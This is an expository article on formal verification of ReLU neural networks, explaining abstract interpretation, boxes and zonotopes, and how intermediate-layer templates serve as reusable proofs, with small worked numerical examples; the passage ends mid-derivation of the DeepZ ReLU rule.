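# Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra as proofs in neural network verification

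## Neural network verification and the shapes it propagates

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that aims to prove that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Interest grew quickly after researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they differ only very slightly from ones it classifies correctly. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) mentions a stop sign that a car's vision system can miss after minor vandalism.

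A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and most tasks people train networks to do don't have one. For example, nobody has a formula for which pictures show a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Verification therefore addresses narrower claims, such as that small changes to a given picture never change its classification.

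The verifiers described here prove such claims by enclosing all the inputs of interest in a shape, computing a second shape that encloses everything the first layer can produce from those inputs, and continuing layer by layer to the output. The general theory behind this method is abstract interpretation. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most popular framework for analysing networks of realistic size.

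### Networks, input regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer maps a vector x to f(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the weights, the vector b holds the biases, and f is the activation function. Training fixes W and b, and after that the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Each layer has two steps. The affine step computes Wx + b, and the activation step applies f to the result. In the networks considered here, f is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces each negative component with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Each component is a neuron. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and in a classifier it outputs one score per class, with the class that scores highest taken as the answer. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, also fit this description, since they are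 affine steps in which most weights are zero and the others repeat.

One very small network will serve as the example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2),

y = a1 + a2.

For the input (−0.5, 0.8), z1 is 0.3 and z2 is −1.3, so a1 is 0.3, a2 is 0 and the output y is 0.3.

A verification problem consists of a network N, a set of inputs X called the input region, and a property P that the outputs must satisfy. P can also be treated as the set of allowed outputs. (Singh and colleagues use the programming terms precondition for X and postcondition for P.) The question is whether N(X) ⊆ P, meaning that every input in X leads to an output in P. In the example, X is a square, and a typical property is an upper limit on the output, y ≤ c for some number c.

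Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. For an image that the network classifies correctly and a small number ε, the input region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The property requires the correct class to score higher than every other class throughout this region. Other regions are possible, such as all rotations of the image by up to a few degrees. Each proof is local, covering only the neighbourhood of one image, so experiments repeat the attempt for many images and count the successes. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a negligible ε makes the result uninformative, while a large one admits images that a network could reasonably put in another class.

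A global property applies to all inputs that meet some condition, not just those near a sample input. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network for avoiding aircraft collisions should advise a right turn whenever another aircraft approaches from the left. Such properties give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to specify for images because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

### Why not test, or compute the answer exactly?

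The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs. One bad output disproves the property being checked, but good outputs confirm it only for the inputs tested, unless one also knows something about how the function behaves between them. There are far too many possible inputs to run them all. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues) considers a picture of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels are nearly white, and allows each of those pixels to become brighter independently of the others. With 64-bit numbers, this region contains more than 10^1154 images.

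Random sampling can also miss violations that are not especially rare. In the example network, the property y ≤ 1.9 fails on about 2.6 per cent of the input square. Twenty inputs drawn uniformly at random would all pass about 60 per cent of the time, but someone looking for an adversarial example would not draw at random.

For a network this small one can simply work out everything it can do. Start with the affine step. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, both the sum and the difference of z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, and every pair that meets those two conditions comes from some input. The reachable pairs (z1, z2) therefore fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). What ReLU does next depends only on the signs:

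| z1 | z2 | (a1, a2) | where these points lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | (z1, z2) | the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| < 0 | ≥ 0 | (0, z2) | on the edge from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| ≥ 0 | < 0 | (z1, 0) | on the edge from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| < 0 | < 0 | (0, 0) | at the corner (0, 0) |

A quarter of the diamond passes through unchanged, and the other three quarters collapse onto that quarter's border. The reachable set of (a1, a2) is exactly the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), defined by a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0 and a1 + a2 ≤ 2. The output y = a1 + a2 is 0 at the corner (0, 0) and 2 along the slanted edge, and it takes every value in between, so its range is exactly [0, 2]. The property y ≤ c therefore holds exactly when c ≥ 2.

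This took four cases because two neurons each have two modes. With n ReLU neurons there are up to 2^n combinations, or 16 for the four-neuron sample network used by Meng and colleagues. Not every combination has to occur. A single layer of m neurons with d inputs can produce only on the order of m^d of them. This bound keeps the number of cases manageable when d = 2 but doesn't help for an image with 784 pixels.

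A better method might avoid the enumeration, but complexity results suggest that no method is always fast. Deciding whether some input in the region leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear constraints describe the region and the property. (The first published proofs had gaps, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired.) Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem and is coNP-complete, so neither problem has an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on all instances unless P = NP. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) showed that the complementary problem stays coNP-hard even with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output, for any input region that contains an open set. The example network has this layout, with very few neurons.

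These results concern the worst case. Exact verifiers exist, and people run them with a time limit and take whatever is proved by then. For large networks, people more often give up exactness.

### Enclosing what the network can reach

An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as all boxes, together with rules for computing with them. Each shape stands for a set of possible neuron values at some layer. The computer stores a short description of the shape, perhaps two numbers for each neuron, even though the set is normally infinite. The concretization function γ maps a description S to γ(S), the set of all points that S represents.

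A transformer is a rule that carries a shape across a layer. If the layer computes the function f, a transformer T takes a shape S and returns a new shape T(S). T is sound if f(γ(S)) ⊆ γ(T(S)) for every S, which means that the new shape contains everything the layer can produce from points in the old one. It may also contain other points. Applying sound transformers in sequence is also sound, because the first shape contains every output of the first layer, and the second contains everything the second layer can produce from any point in the first shape. One can therefore design and check a transformer for each kind of layer separately, and use it in networks of any depth.

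A verification run then has three steps.

1. Choose a shape that contains the input region X.
2. Push it through the network, applying the transformer of each layer in turn. Call the last shape S_out. By soundness N(X) ⊆ γ(S_out).
3. Test whether every point of γ(S_out) has the property P. If so, N(X) ⊆ P and the property is proved.

If the test in step 3 fails, the property may still hold, because the point of the output shape that violates it may be one the network never produces. Gehr and colleagues give an example in which the input region consists of the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The function computes y1 = 2·x1 − x2 and leaves the second coordinate unchanged, and the property is y1 ≥ −2. The property holds because y1 is −1, 1, −1 and 2 on the four points. The smallest upright rectangle enclosing the points has x1 from 0 to 2 and x2 from 1 to 3, so it also includes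 the corner (0, 3), where y1 is −3. The verifier cannot distinguish this corner from a real input, so it must return "unknown". A tighter shape that cuts off the corner proves the property.

In this case the problem arose in step 1. For local robustness with a limit ε per pixel, the region is itself a box, so the first shape can be exact and the surplus enters in step 2. The surplus also builds up, because each transformer encloses a shape that already includes all the surplus from earlier layers. Even choosing the best possible transformer at every layer does not fix this. Singh and colleagues note that two best transformers applied in sequence need not give the best result for the two layers combined.

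A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property. The three-step method is sound but in general incomplete. In Meng and colleagues' terms, a sound verifier may raise false alarms but never misses a violation. They explain that designers mostly accept incompleteness because soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time are very hard to achieve together. Designers keep soundness because a proof that might be wrong is of little use, whereas an "unknown" only wastes the effort of running the verifier. Sound but incomplete methods typically run in polynomial time, according to *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions with formal guarantees.

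### Stable and unstable neurons

Most of the surplus in a ReLU network arises at particular neurons, which a verifier can identify in advance. Before applying a ReLU, the verifier computes a range [l, u] certain to contain the neuron's input z. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves z unchanged over the whole range. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. In both cases ReLU is linear on the range, and the neuron is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the bend at 0 falls inside the range, and the neuron is called unstable.

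Zonotopes and polyhedra lose little precision at stable neurons, because these neurons act as linear functions, which both shapes follow exactly. At an unstable neuron the true set of values bends, so a convex shape (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points) generally has to include some points outside that set. Nearly all verifiers that scale use convex shapes. Exact methods have to split into cases only at unstable neurons.

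Whether a neuron is classified as stable or unstable depends on the computed range as well as the network. A loose range can make a neuron unstable even though its real inputs never change sign, and the resulting over-approximation loosens the ranges in the next layer. Tighter bounds in early layers therefore help a good deal. They would not help in the example network, because z1 and z2 both take every value from −2 to 2. Every sound range therefore includes both signs, so both neurons are unstable for any sound verifier.

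### From program analysis to AI2

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a theory for analysing computer programs, long before it was used on neural networks. In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot (2021) contrasts monitoring a running program, which covers one execution at a time, with static analysis, whose conclusions hold for all executions. Albarghouthi traces the practice of proving a program correct piece by piece to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing verified a small factorial routine by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas.

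A trained network is a program that is easy to analyze in one respect, because it has no loops, but it has an enormous number of non-linear steps. The abstract domains that worked well for ordinary software did not suit this combination, so specialists have built new ones for networks.

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had already applied intervals to neural networks in 2010, but AI2, the analyzer that Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, established the approach. They rewrote each layer as a set of affine functions with conditions attached, so that AI2 could analyse it using any domain that supports a few standard operations. At a ReLU, AI2 cut the shape in two where the neuron's input changes sign, set the neuron's output to zero on the negative part, and covered both parts with a single new shape. A variant kept a limited number of separate shapes instead of merging them all, which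 proved stronger properties but required more computation.

The evaluation used ten images from each of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and tested whether the classification stayed the same under six levels of brightening. AI2 proved useful robustness properties for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks of 1,200 neurons or more, it took a few minutes, while Reluplex, an exact solver from the year before, took hours. Zonotopes proved substantially more of the properties than boxes did.

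Networks of that size are small by present standards. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran DeepPoly, which keeps a linear lower and a linear upper bound for each neuron, on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. None of the other DeepPoly implementations they tried could finish analyzing that network. Finishing means computing bounds for the outputs. Whether those bounds are tight enough to prove a given property depends on the shapes the analysis propagates.

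## How a shape at a hidden layer encodes a proof

A verifier that works layer by layer computes a shape at every layer but compares only the last one with the property. However, a single shape at a hidden layer is enough to prove the property if it meets two conditions.

### Two obligations

Cut the network after layer k. The layers up to and including layer k are the prefix, which computes a function pre. The layers after it are the suffix, which computes a function suf, so N(x) = suf(pre(x)) for every input x. As before, X is the input region and P is the set of allowed outputs. A set T of possible values for the neurons of layer k proves the property if it meets two obligations:

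- **Prefix obligation:** pre(X) ⊆ T. Every input in X leads to a point of T.
- **Suffix obligation:** suf(T) ⊆ P. Every point of T leads to an allowed output.

The argument is short. If x is in X, then pre(x) is in T, so suf(pre(x)), which is N(x), is in P.

Together, the obligations mean that T must lie between two sets. The smaller set is pre(X), which contains exactly the points that inputs in X can reach. The larger set, which we call the safe set, contains every point at layer k that the suffix sends to an allowed output. If the property is true, pre(X) lies inside the safe set, so T = pre(X) works at every layer. If the property is false, some reachable point lies outside the safe set, so no T works. Every true property therefore has a proof of this form if T can be any set. But a verifier works with a limited family of shapes, which may not include one that lies between the two sets.

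If we cut the example network after the ReLU, pre(X) is the triangle with a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0 and a1 + a2 ≤ 2. For the property y ≤ 3, the safe set is all points with a1 + a2 ≤ 3. Raising the triangle's limit on a1 + a2 from 2 to 2.5 gives a slightly larger triangle that contains pre(X) and lies inside the safe set, so it proves the property.

### Intermediate assertions in program proofs

Piece-by-piece proofs of computer programs have the same structure. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) set out rules for statements of the form "if condition A holds before program Q runs, condition B holds when it finishes". He credited the treatment essentially to Robert Floyd. His rule of composition joins two such statements through an intermediate assertion M, which plays the same role as T. If running Q1 from A guarantees M, and running Q2 from M guarantees B, then running Q1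 and then Q2 from A guarantees B.

One of Hoare's examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a quotient q and a remainder r. It begins with the assignments r := x and q := 0. After the first, x = r + y·0 holds. It follows that x = r + y·q holds after the second, and the rest of the proof relies on this relation.

The rule of composition needs the same M on both sides. When the two sides don't match exactly, Hoare's rules of consequence let one replace a proven result with anything it implies, and a precondition with anything that implies it. A network verifier takes this step when it computes a shape S at layer k and then checks that S lies inside T. Hoare also had to restrict his statements to programs that finish, but a network without loops always finishes.

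In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues applied the idea to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network they studied has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Each intermediate assertion was a pattern that fixed some of a layer's neurons as on (positive output) or off (zero output) and left the rest free. They found candidate patterns by fitting decision trees to recorded activations, then tried to prove both obligations with the exact solver Reluplex.

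For one property, Reluplex needed about 31 minutes on the whole network. With a pattern at layer 5, the suffix obligation took 5 minutes and the prefix obligation took 2, though the suffix proof succeeded only after the researchers constrained 48 neurons of that layer. For two other properties, they found no single pattern that covered the input region, so they split each proof into parts. The best patterns covered 5,276 of 7,618 sample inputs for one property and 256 of 441 for the other.

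Their definition of a layer property is slightly weaker than the suffix obligation. It requires only that every input whose neuron values match the pattern receive an allowed output. *Prophecy* (2025), which describes a tool for extracting such patterns, keeps this definition. The suffix obligation covers all points of T, including points that no input can produce. It therefore requires more than the property needs, but one can check it without analysing the prefix.

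### Templates and the soundness proof

A verifier based on abstract interpretation usually can't compute pre(X) or suf(T) exactly, so it must meet both obligations with over-approximations. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) introduced templates, shapes stored at a hidden layer for use in proofs. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) used templates in a tool called FANC and defined the terms precisely.

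The definitions refer to an analyzer, the part of the verifier that propagates shapes. A(R, f) denotes the set of points in the shape that the analyzer returns when it starts from region R and applies function f. Soundness, as for a single transformer, means that f(t) ∈ A(R, f) for every t in R.

A **template** at layer k is any set T of points with one coordinate for each neuron in that layer. A template is **valid** if A(T, suf) ⊆ P, meaning that the analyzer proves the property when it starts from T and runs through the suffix. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, calling a shape a template only once a verifier has certified it.

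Whether a template is valid depends on the analyzer as well as the network. In the example network, every point of the exact triangle satisfies the property y ≤ 2. However, an analyzer that works with boxes encloses the triangle in the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] and computes that y lies between 0 and 4, so it cannot prove the property. The triangle is therefore not a valid template for that analyzer, but it is valid for one that can use the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2 directly.

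Ugare and colleagues prove a soundness theorem: if T is valid and A(X, pre) ⊆ T, then N(x) ∈ P for every x in X.

1. A(T, suf) ⊆ P, because T is valid.
2. suf(t) ∈ A(T, suf) for every t in T, because the analyzer is sound on the suffix.
3. So suf(t) ∈ P for every t in T, by lines 1 and 2. This is the suffix obligation.
4. A(X, pre) ⊆ T, by assumption.
5. So suf(t) ∈ P for every t in A(X, pre), by lines 3 and 4.
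6. pre(x) ∈ A(X, pre) for every x in X, because the analyzer is sound on the prefix. Together with line 4, this gives the prefix obligation.
7. So suf(pre(x)) ∈ P for every x in X, by lines 5 and 6, and suf(pre(x)) is N(x).

The proof relies on soundness in lines 2 and 6, but the two lines need not use the same analyzer. Fischer and colleagues allow one verifier for checking templates and another for propagating new input regions. They also point out that how someone finds a template does not affect soundness. One can guess T, learn it from data or take it from an earlier run, and the proof is valid as long as T passes the check.

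Line 5 applies the result for T to the smaller set A(X, pre) without running the analyzer on that set, since what is true of every point in T is true of every point in a subset. The theorem therefore holds even for analyses that are not monotone, where a smaller starting shape can produce a larger result. DeepZ, a verifier that propagates zonotopes, is not monotone, so it could in principle fail when started from A(X, pre) even though it succeeded from T.

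### One suffix proof for three queries

Ugare and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

x3 = 5·x1 + 5·x2 and x4 = 5·x1 − 5·x2,

followed by a ReLU and an output layer with scores o1 and o2. The property is o1 > o2. They count the affine step and the ReLU as separate layers, which lets them place the template between the two. The output layer used here is a stand-in with convenient numbers and not the one in their network:

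o1 = ReLU(x3) + 1 and o2 = ReLU(x4).

The first input box has x1 in [0, 0.1] and x2 in [0.3, 0.4]. The smallest value of x3 is 5·0 + 5·0.3 = 1.5 and the largest is 5·0.1 + 5·0.4 = 2.5. The smallest value of x4 is 5·0 − 5·0.4 = −2 and the largest is 5·0.1 − 5·0.3 = −1. The same arithmetic for the other two boxes gives the following ranges.

| Input box (x1 × x2) | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] × [0.3, 0.4] | [1.5, 2.5] | [−2, −1] |
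| [0.05, 0.15] × [0.15, 0.25] | [1, 2] | [−1, 0] |
| [0.2, 0.25] × [0.25, 0.3] | [2.25, 2.75] | [−0.5, 0] |
| Template T | [0.5, 3.5] | [−2, 1] |

The template T in the last row contains all three images. We can check that it is valid by propagating it through the suffix. ReLU(x3) lies in [0.5, 3.5], so o1 lies in [1.5, 4.5]. ReLU(x4) lies in [0, 1], and so does o2. Since o1 is at least 1.5 and o2 is at most 1, o1 > o2 throughout T.

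That one calculation settles the suffix obligation for all three input boxes. The verifier then only has to compute each box's image and compare the four endpoints of its two intervals with those of T. In a network with many layers after the cut, this comparison replaces running each box through all of those layers.

T covers more than the three boxes. An input lands in T exactly when x1 + x2 is between 0.1 and 0.7 and x1 − x2 is between −0.4 and 0.2, which describes a tilted rectangle in the input plane. Part of this rectangle lies outside the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. For example, the corner (0.5, 1) of T would require x2 = −0.05. Such points do not invalidate the proof, because the suffix calculation succeeds on them too. A larger template is better as long as it stays valid, and FANC obtains its templates by growing a box for as long as the analysis succeeds.

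### What "connected" means here

Ugare and colleagues informally describe templates as connected symbolic shapes at an intermediate layer. A set is connected if it is all in one piece, which for the sets that matter here means that a path inside the set joins any two of its points.

One piece can suffice because ReLU networks are continuous. A small enough change to the input changes every neuron only slightly, so a path through the input region becomes a path at layer k. If X is connected, then so is pre(X). If T contains pre(X) and is made of several closed pieces that don't touch, all of pre(X) lies in a single piece, and the proof for X doesn't need the others.

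The formal definitions require the input region to be connected but allow a template to be any set. The soundness proof doesn't need either to be connected. Most tools use boxes, zonotopes or polyhedra, which are convex and therefore connected, so whether the definitions require connectedness makes no difference to them.

Continuity guarantees that the reachable set is connected, but a convex shape may still not fit it closely. In the example network, suppose x1 is fixed at 0 and x2 ranges from −1 to 1. Then z1 = x2 and z2 = −x2, so at most one of a1 and a2 is positive. The reachable points form an L, made of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The L is connected but not convex. Any convex shape that contains it also contains (0.5, 0.5), which none of these inputs produces.

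A connected shape at layer k can also correspond to inputs that are far apart. On the same line of inputs, the network outputs y = |x2|, so the single range y ≥ 0.5 corresponds to all inputs with x2 ≤ −0.5 or x2 ≥ 0.5. Similarly, Gopinath and colleagues found that their patterns, which are convex at their own layer, in general correspond to unions of convex regions in the input space. This is partly why a template built for one input region can also cover another that barely overlaps it.

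Some input regions are already in several pieces. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties concerns intruders at an angle above 0.7 radians or below −0.7 radians. A single connected T that covers the images of both pieces might still work as a proof, but only if everything it includes between them is safe. Otherwise, each piece needs its own proof.

FANC keeps several templates and looks for one that contains the whole image of the query. It can therefore miss a proof when the templates cover the image only together. If we cut the template of the worked example in two at x3 = 2, both halves are valid. The image of the second input box fits in the left half, and the image of the third fits in the right half. The image of the first runs from x3 = 1.5 to 2.5, so it fits in neither, even though each of its points lies in a valid half.

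### A verdict, one shape, or a chain of shapes

A verifier can store different amounts of its work. The worked example gives three possibilities.

| Stored | In the worked example | Left to check |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | "o1 > o2 holds on the first input box" | the whole network again |
| One shape | [0.5, 3.5] × [−2, 1] before the ReLU | the prefix and the suffix |
| A chain of shapes | the same box, then [0.5, 3.5] × [0, 1] after the ReLU, then [1.5, 4.5] × [0, 1] at the output | each layer by itself |

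A verdict indicates that a proof exists but doesn't include it. A stored shape outlines the proof and leaves two smaller problems, which are to show that the earlier layers map every input into the shape and that the later layers map the whole shape to allowed outputs. Either problem may still span many layers. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) define a chain of sets S1, …, Sn, one per layer, such that the first layer maps all of X into S1, each later layer maps all of Si into Si+1, and Sn contains only allowed outputs. Each condition involves only one layer, so a computer can check them all in parallel.

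Cheng and Yan also consider keeping only some of the sets. Each check then has to cover all the layers between one stored set and the next. A single template is the extreme case, where only one hidden set is kept. For boxes in a network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, a chain over the hidden layers takes 2,800 numbers and a single template takes 400. The full chain is useful to someone who wants to check the result without trusting the verifier. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) treat the output of an external verifier as a certificate that still needs checking.

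### Shapes written in terms of earlier neurons

Some abstract domains describe a neuron by means of neurons in earlier layers. In the example network, such a description of the values before the ReLU might read

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

This describes a set of points (x1, x2, z1, z2) in four dimensions. The suffix takes only z1 and z2 as input, so the description can't serve as a template until it is projected onto layer k. The projection keeps every pair (z1, z2) for which some x1 and x2 meet the conditions. Ugare and colleagues include this step in their definition of what a shape represents at a layer, which collects all the points of the shape and then drops the coordinates that belong to other layers. Here the result is the diamond from the previous section, with z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 both between −2 and 2.

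Projection removes the link between the neurons and the inputs. The four-dimensional description supports a proof that y ≥ x1 + x2, since y ≥ z1 and z1 = x1 + x2. The diamond does not, because it no longer records which input produced which point. For a property that concerns outputs alone, an exact projection loses nothing in principle. The suffix computes the same output from a given pair (z1, z2) whatever input it came from. (If a later layer also reads values from before layer k, as in networks with skip connections, the template has to include those values as well.)

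Tools often go further and replace the projected shape with a box, because boxes are fast to compare, but this can lose a lot of precision. The smallest box around the diamond is [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], which contains the point (2, 2). That point gives y = 4, but it would require x1 = 2, which is outside the input region. An exact analysis of the suffix can therefore prove y ≤ 2 from the diamond, but no bound below 4 from the box.

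Fischer and colleagues propagate zonotopes but store boxes, which can make the proof fail. In their example, a zonotope lies entirely on the correct side of a decision boundary, but its bounding box crosses the boundary. They shrink the box until the suffix proof succeeds again. The shrunken box is a valid template, though it may no longer contain the original zonotope.

The same loss can break a chain, because correct bounds at every layer form a proof only if each set of bounds follows from the one before. In the example network, the exact ranges of the individual neurons are [−2, 2] for z1 and z2, [0, 2] for a1 and a2, and [0, 2] for y. These ranges do not form a proof, because those of a1 and a2 imply only that y ≤ 4. The bound y ≤ 2 depends on the relation a1 + a2 ≤ 2, which separate ranges cannot express.

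### How a proof attempt fails

Take again the true property y ≤ 3 in the example network. Here are three candidates for T after the ReLU:

| Candidate T | Prefix obligation | Suffix obligation |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 both in [0, 1.5] | fails: input (1, 1) leads to (2, 0) | holds: y ≤ 3 |
| a1 and a2 both in [0, 2] | holds | fails: (2, 2) gives y = 4 |
| a1, a2 ≥ 0 and a1 + a2 ≤ 2.5 | holds | holds: y ≤ 2.5 |

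The smaller square leaves out the reachable point (2, 0). That point is safe, because its output is 2, but a template doesn't have to include every safe point. The larger square includes the unsafe point (2, 2), but no input in the region produces it. Neither failure is evidence against the property. No other box would work either, because any box that contains the reachable triangle also contains the larger square, and therefore (2, 2).

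An obligation can also hold while the analysis fails to show it. Cheng and Yan give an example with four neurons:

n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), n2 = ReLU(−2·x1 + x2), n3 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

n4 = ReLU(2·n1 + 2·n2 − n3).

For inputs between −1 and 1, a box analysis gives n4 the range [0, 12], which serves as the stored shape. When the input region is enlarged so that both inputs may go up to 1.1, the box analysis gives [0, 12.4], which doesn't fit inside [0, 12], so the check fails. But an exact solver confirms that the true maximum of n4 on the larger region is only 6.2, so the prefix obligation holds comfortably. The box analysis overestimates because it adds the largest values of n1 and n2, both 3.1, although each is 0 wherever the other reaches its largest value. With a more precise method for the first two layers, the proof succeeds.

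An unsafe point t in T does not disprove the property until someone finds an x in X with pre(x) = t. When a computed shape doesn't fit into any template, the algorithm of Fischer and colleagues continues from that shape through the suffix, as an ordinary run would. They prove that their algorithm is then at least as precise as the verifier it builds on, provided that stopping at layer k and restarting from the computed shape gives the same result as an uninterrupted run. Under that condition, a failed match adds running time but doesn't reduce precision.

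If every shape that meets the prefix obligation is too coarse for the suffix, a weaker option is available. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) suggests building a smaller set that only has to contain the layer-k values of the training inputs. If the suffix obligation holds for this set, the engineers accept the proof conditionally and add a monitor to the running system, which raises a warning whenever an input's layer-k values fall outside the set. The monitor tests the prefix obligation on each input as it arrives, in place of a proof for the whole region. Any input that passes the test has a safe output, but there is no guarantee of how many inputs will pass.

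## Boxes and zonotopes

The verifier's abstract domain determines which shapes can serve as proofs. Boxes and zonotopes are two of the simplest domains in use. With boxes, the verifier loses no precision at a ReLU but usually loses some at an affine step. Zonotopes represent the result of every affine step exactly and lose precision only at unstable ReLUs.

### Boxes

A box gives each neuron an interval [l, u]. One can also store the interval's centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2, so that every value in the interval has the form c + r·e with e between −1 and 1. For a whole layer, c and r are vectors.

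Suppose the next step computes Wx + b. Neuron i adds up the products Wij·xj and the bias bi. Replacing each xj with cj + rj·ej shows that the sum is centred on its value at c, and that each ej can move it by up to |Wij|·rj in either direction. In a box the ej vary independently, so they can all push the sum the same way at once. The new box therefore has

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe an equivalent calculation on the endpoints. PyRAT, the verifier they develop at the French research organisation CEA, splits W into its positive entries W+ and its negative entries W−. The lower ends are then W+l + W−u + b and the upper ends are W+u + W−l + b.

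A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This is exact because ReLU is continuous and never decreases, so it takes every value between its values at the endpoints and no others. ReLU also acts on each neuron separately, so the image of a box is exactly another box.

In the example network, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so z1 and z2 have radius 2 and lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, a1 and a2 lie in [0, 2], so each has centre 1 and radius 1. Their sum y has centre 2 and radius 2, so the box analysis gives it the range [0, 4], while its true range is [0, 2].

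### What a box loses when neurons share an input

The surplus comes from the corner (z1, z2) = (2, 2). No input reaches it, because z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The box includes this corner because it doesn't represent the fact that both neurons depend on x2, with opposite signs.

Albarghouthi gives a more extreme case, a network that computes −x and adds it to x. The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] a box analysis returns [−1, 1].

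The loss of precision can compound from layer to layer. Applying the example's affine step, which sends (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), twice doubles each input, so after ten applications with no ReLU in between, the values lie between −32 and 32. The box radius doubles each time and reaches 1,024, because each box step takes absolute values of the weights, which prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling later. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, warn that in networks as deep as ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the imprecision of a naive analysis can grow exponentially until the numbers overflow.

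### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the signs. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g1, …, gm called generators, and it consists of all points

c + e1·g1 + … + em·gm, with each ei between −1 and 1.

The numbers ei are the error terms, which many papers call noise symbols. Each generator stretches the shape equally far in two opposite directions, so the shape is symmetric about c. In the plane, one generator gives a line segment and two give a parallelogram. Each further generator in a new direction adds another pair of parallel edges. A box is a zonotope in which each generator changes the value of only one neuron.

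One can also describe a zonotope by writing each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of error terms. Neurons that share an error term vary together. Each neuron's range is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

Affine steps are exact because they keep this form. If G is the matrix whose columns are the generators, then

W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e

for every choice of e. The image is therefore exactly the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WG, and the number of generators stays the same. Over several affine steps, the weight matrices are multiplied together with their signs intact. Absolute values enter only when someone asks for a range.

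In the example, x1 and x2 can serve as the first two error terms, since each lies between −1 and 1. The formulas z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 describe a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1). This zonotope is exactly the diamond of reachable values, which fills half of the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2].

The same arithmetic settles the four-point example of Gehr and colleagues, where a box could not prove that y1 = 2·x1 − x2 is at least −2. They enclose the points in the zonotope

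x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3.

Substituting gives y1 = 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3, which lies in [−2, 2], so the property holds.

Shared error terms also matter when a property compares two outputs. In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, the outputs are y0 = 3·e0 + 2·e1 − 2 and y1 = e0 + 2·e1, and the property is y0 ≤ y1. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they don't show whether the property holds. In the difference y0 − y1, the 2·e1 terms cancel and leave 2·e0 − 2, which is never positive, so the property holds. PyRAT therefore appends a layer that computes such differences, and it checks the property on that layer's output.

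### The DeepZ rule for an unstable neuron

At a stable neuron, the zonotope analysis either copies the formula for z or replaces it with 0. At an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], it encloses the graph of ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new error term to cover the gap between them.

Let the lines have slope λ, between 0 and 1. The height of the graph above the line λz is ReLU(z) − λz. For negative z this is −λz, and for positive z it is (1 − λ)z. It is never negative and equals 0 at z = 0, so the lower line is λz itself. Its largest value occurs at one end of the range, where it is either −λl (at z = l) or (1 − λ)u (at z = u). The strip has to be as tall as the larger of the two. Raising λ increases −λl and decreases (1 − λ)u, so the strip is shortest when they are equal:

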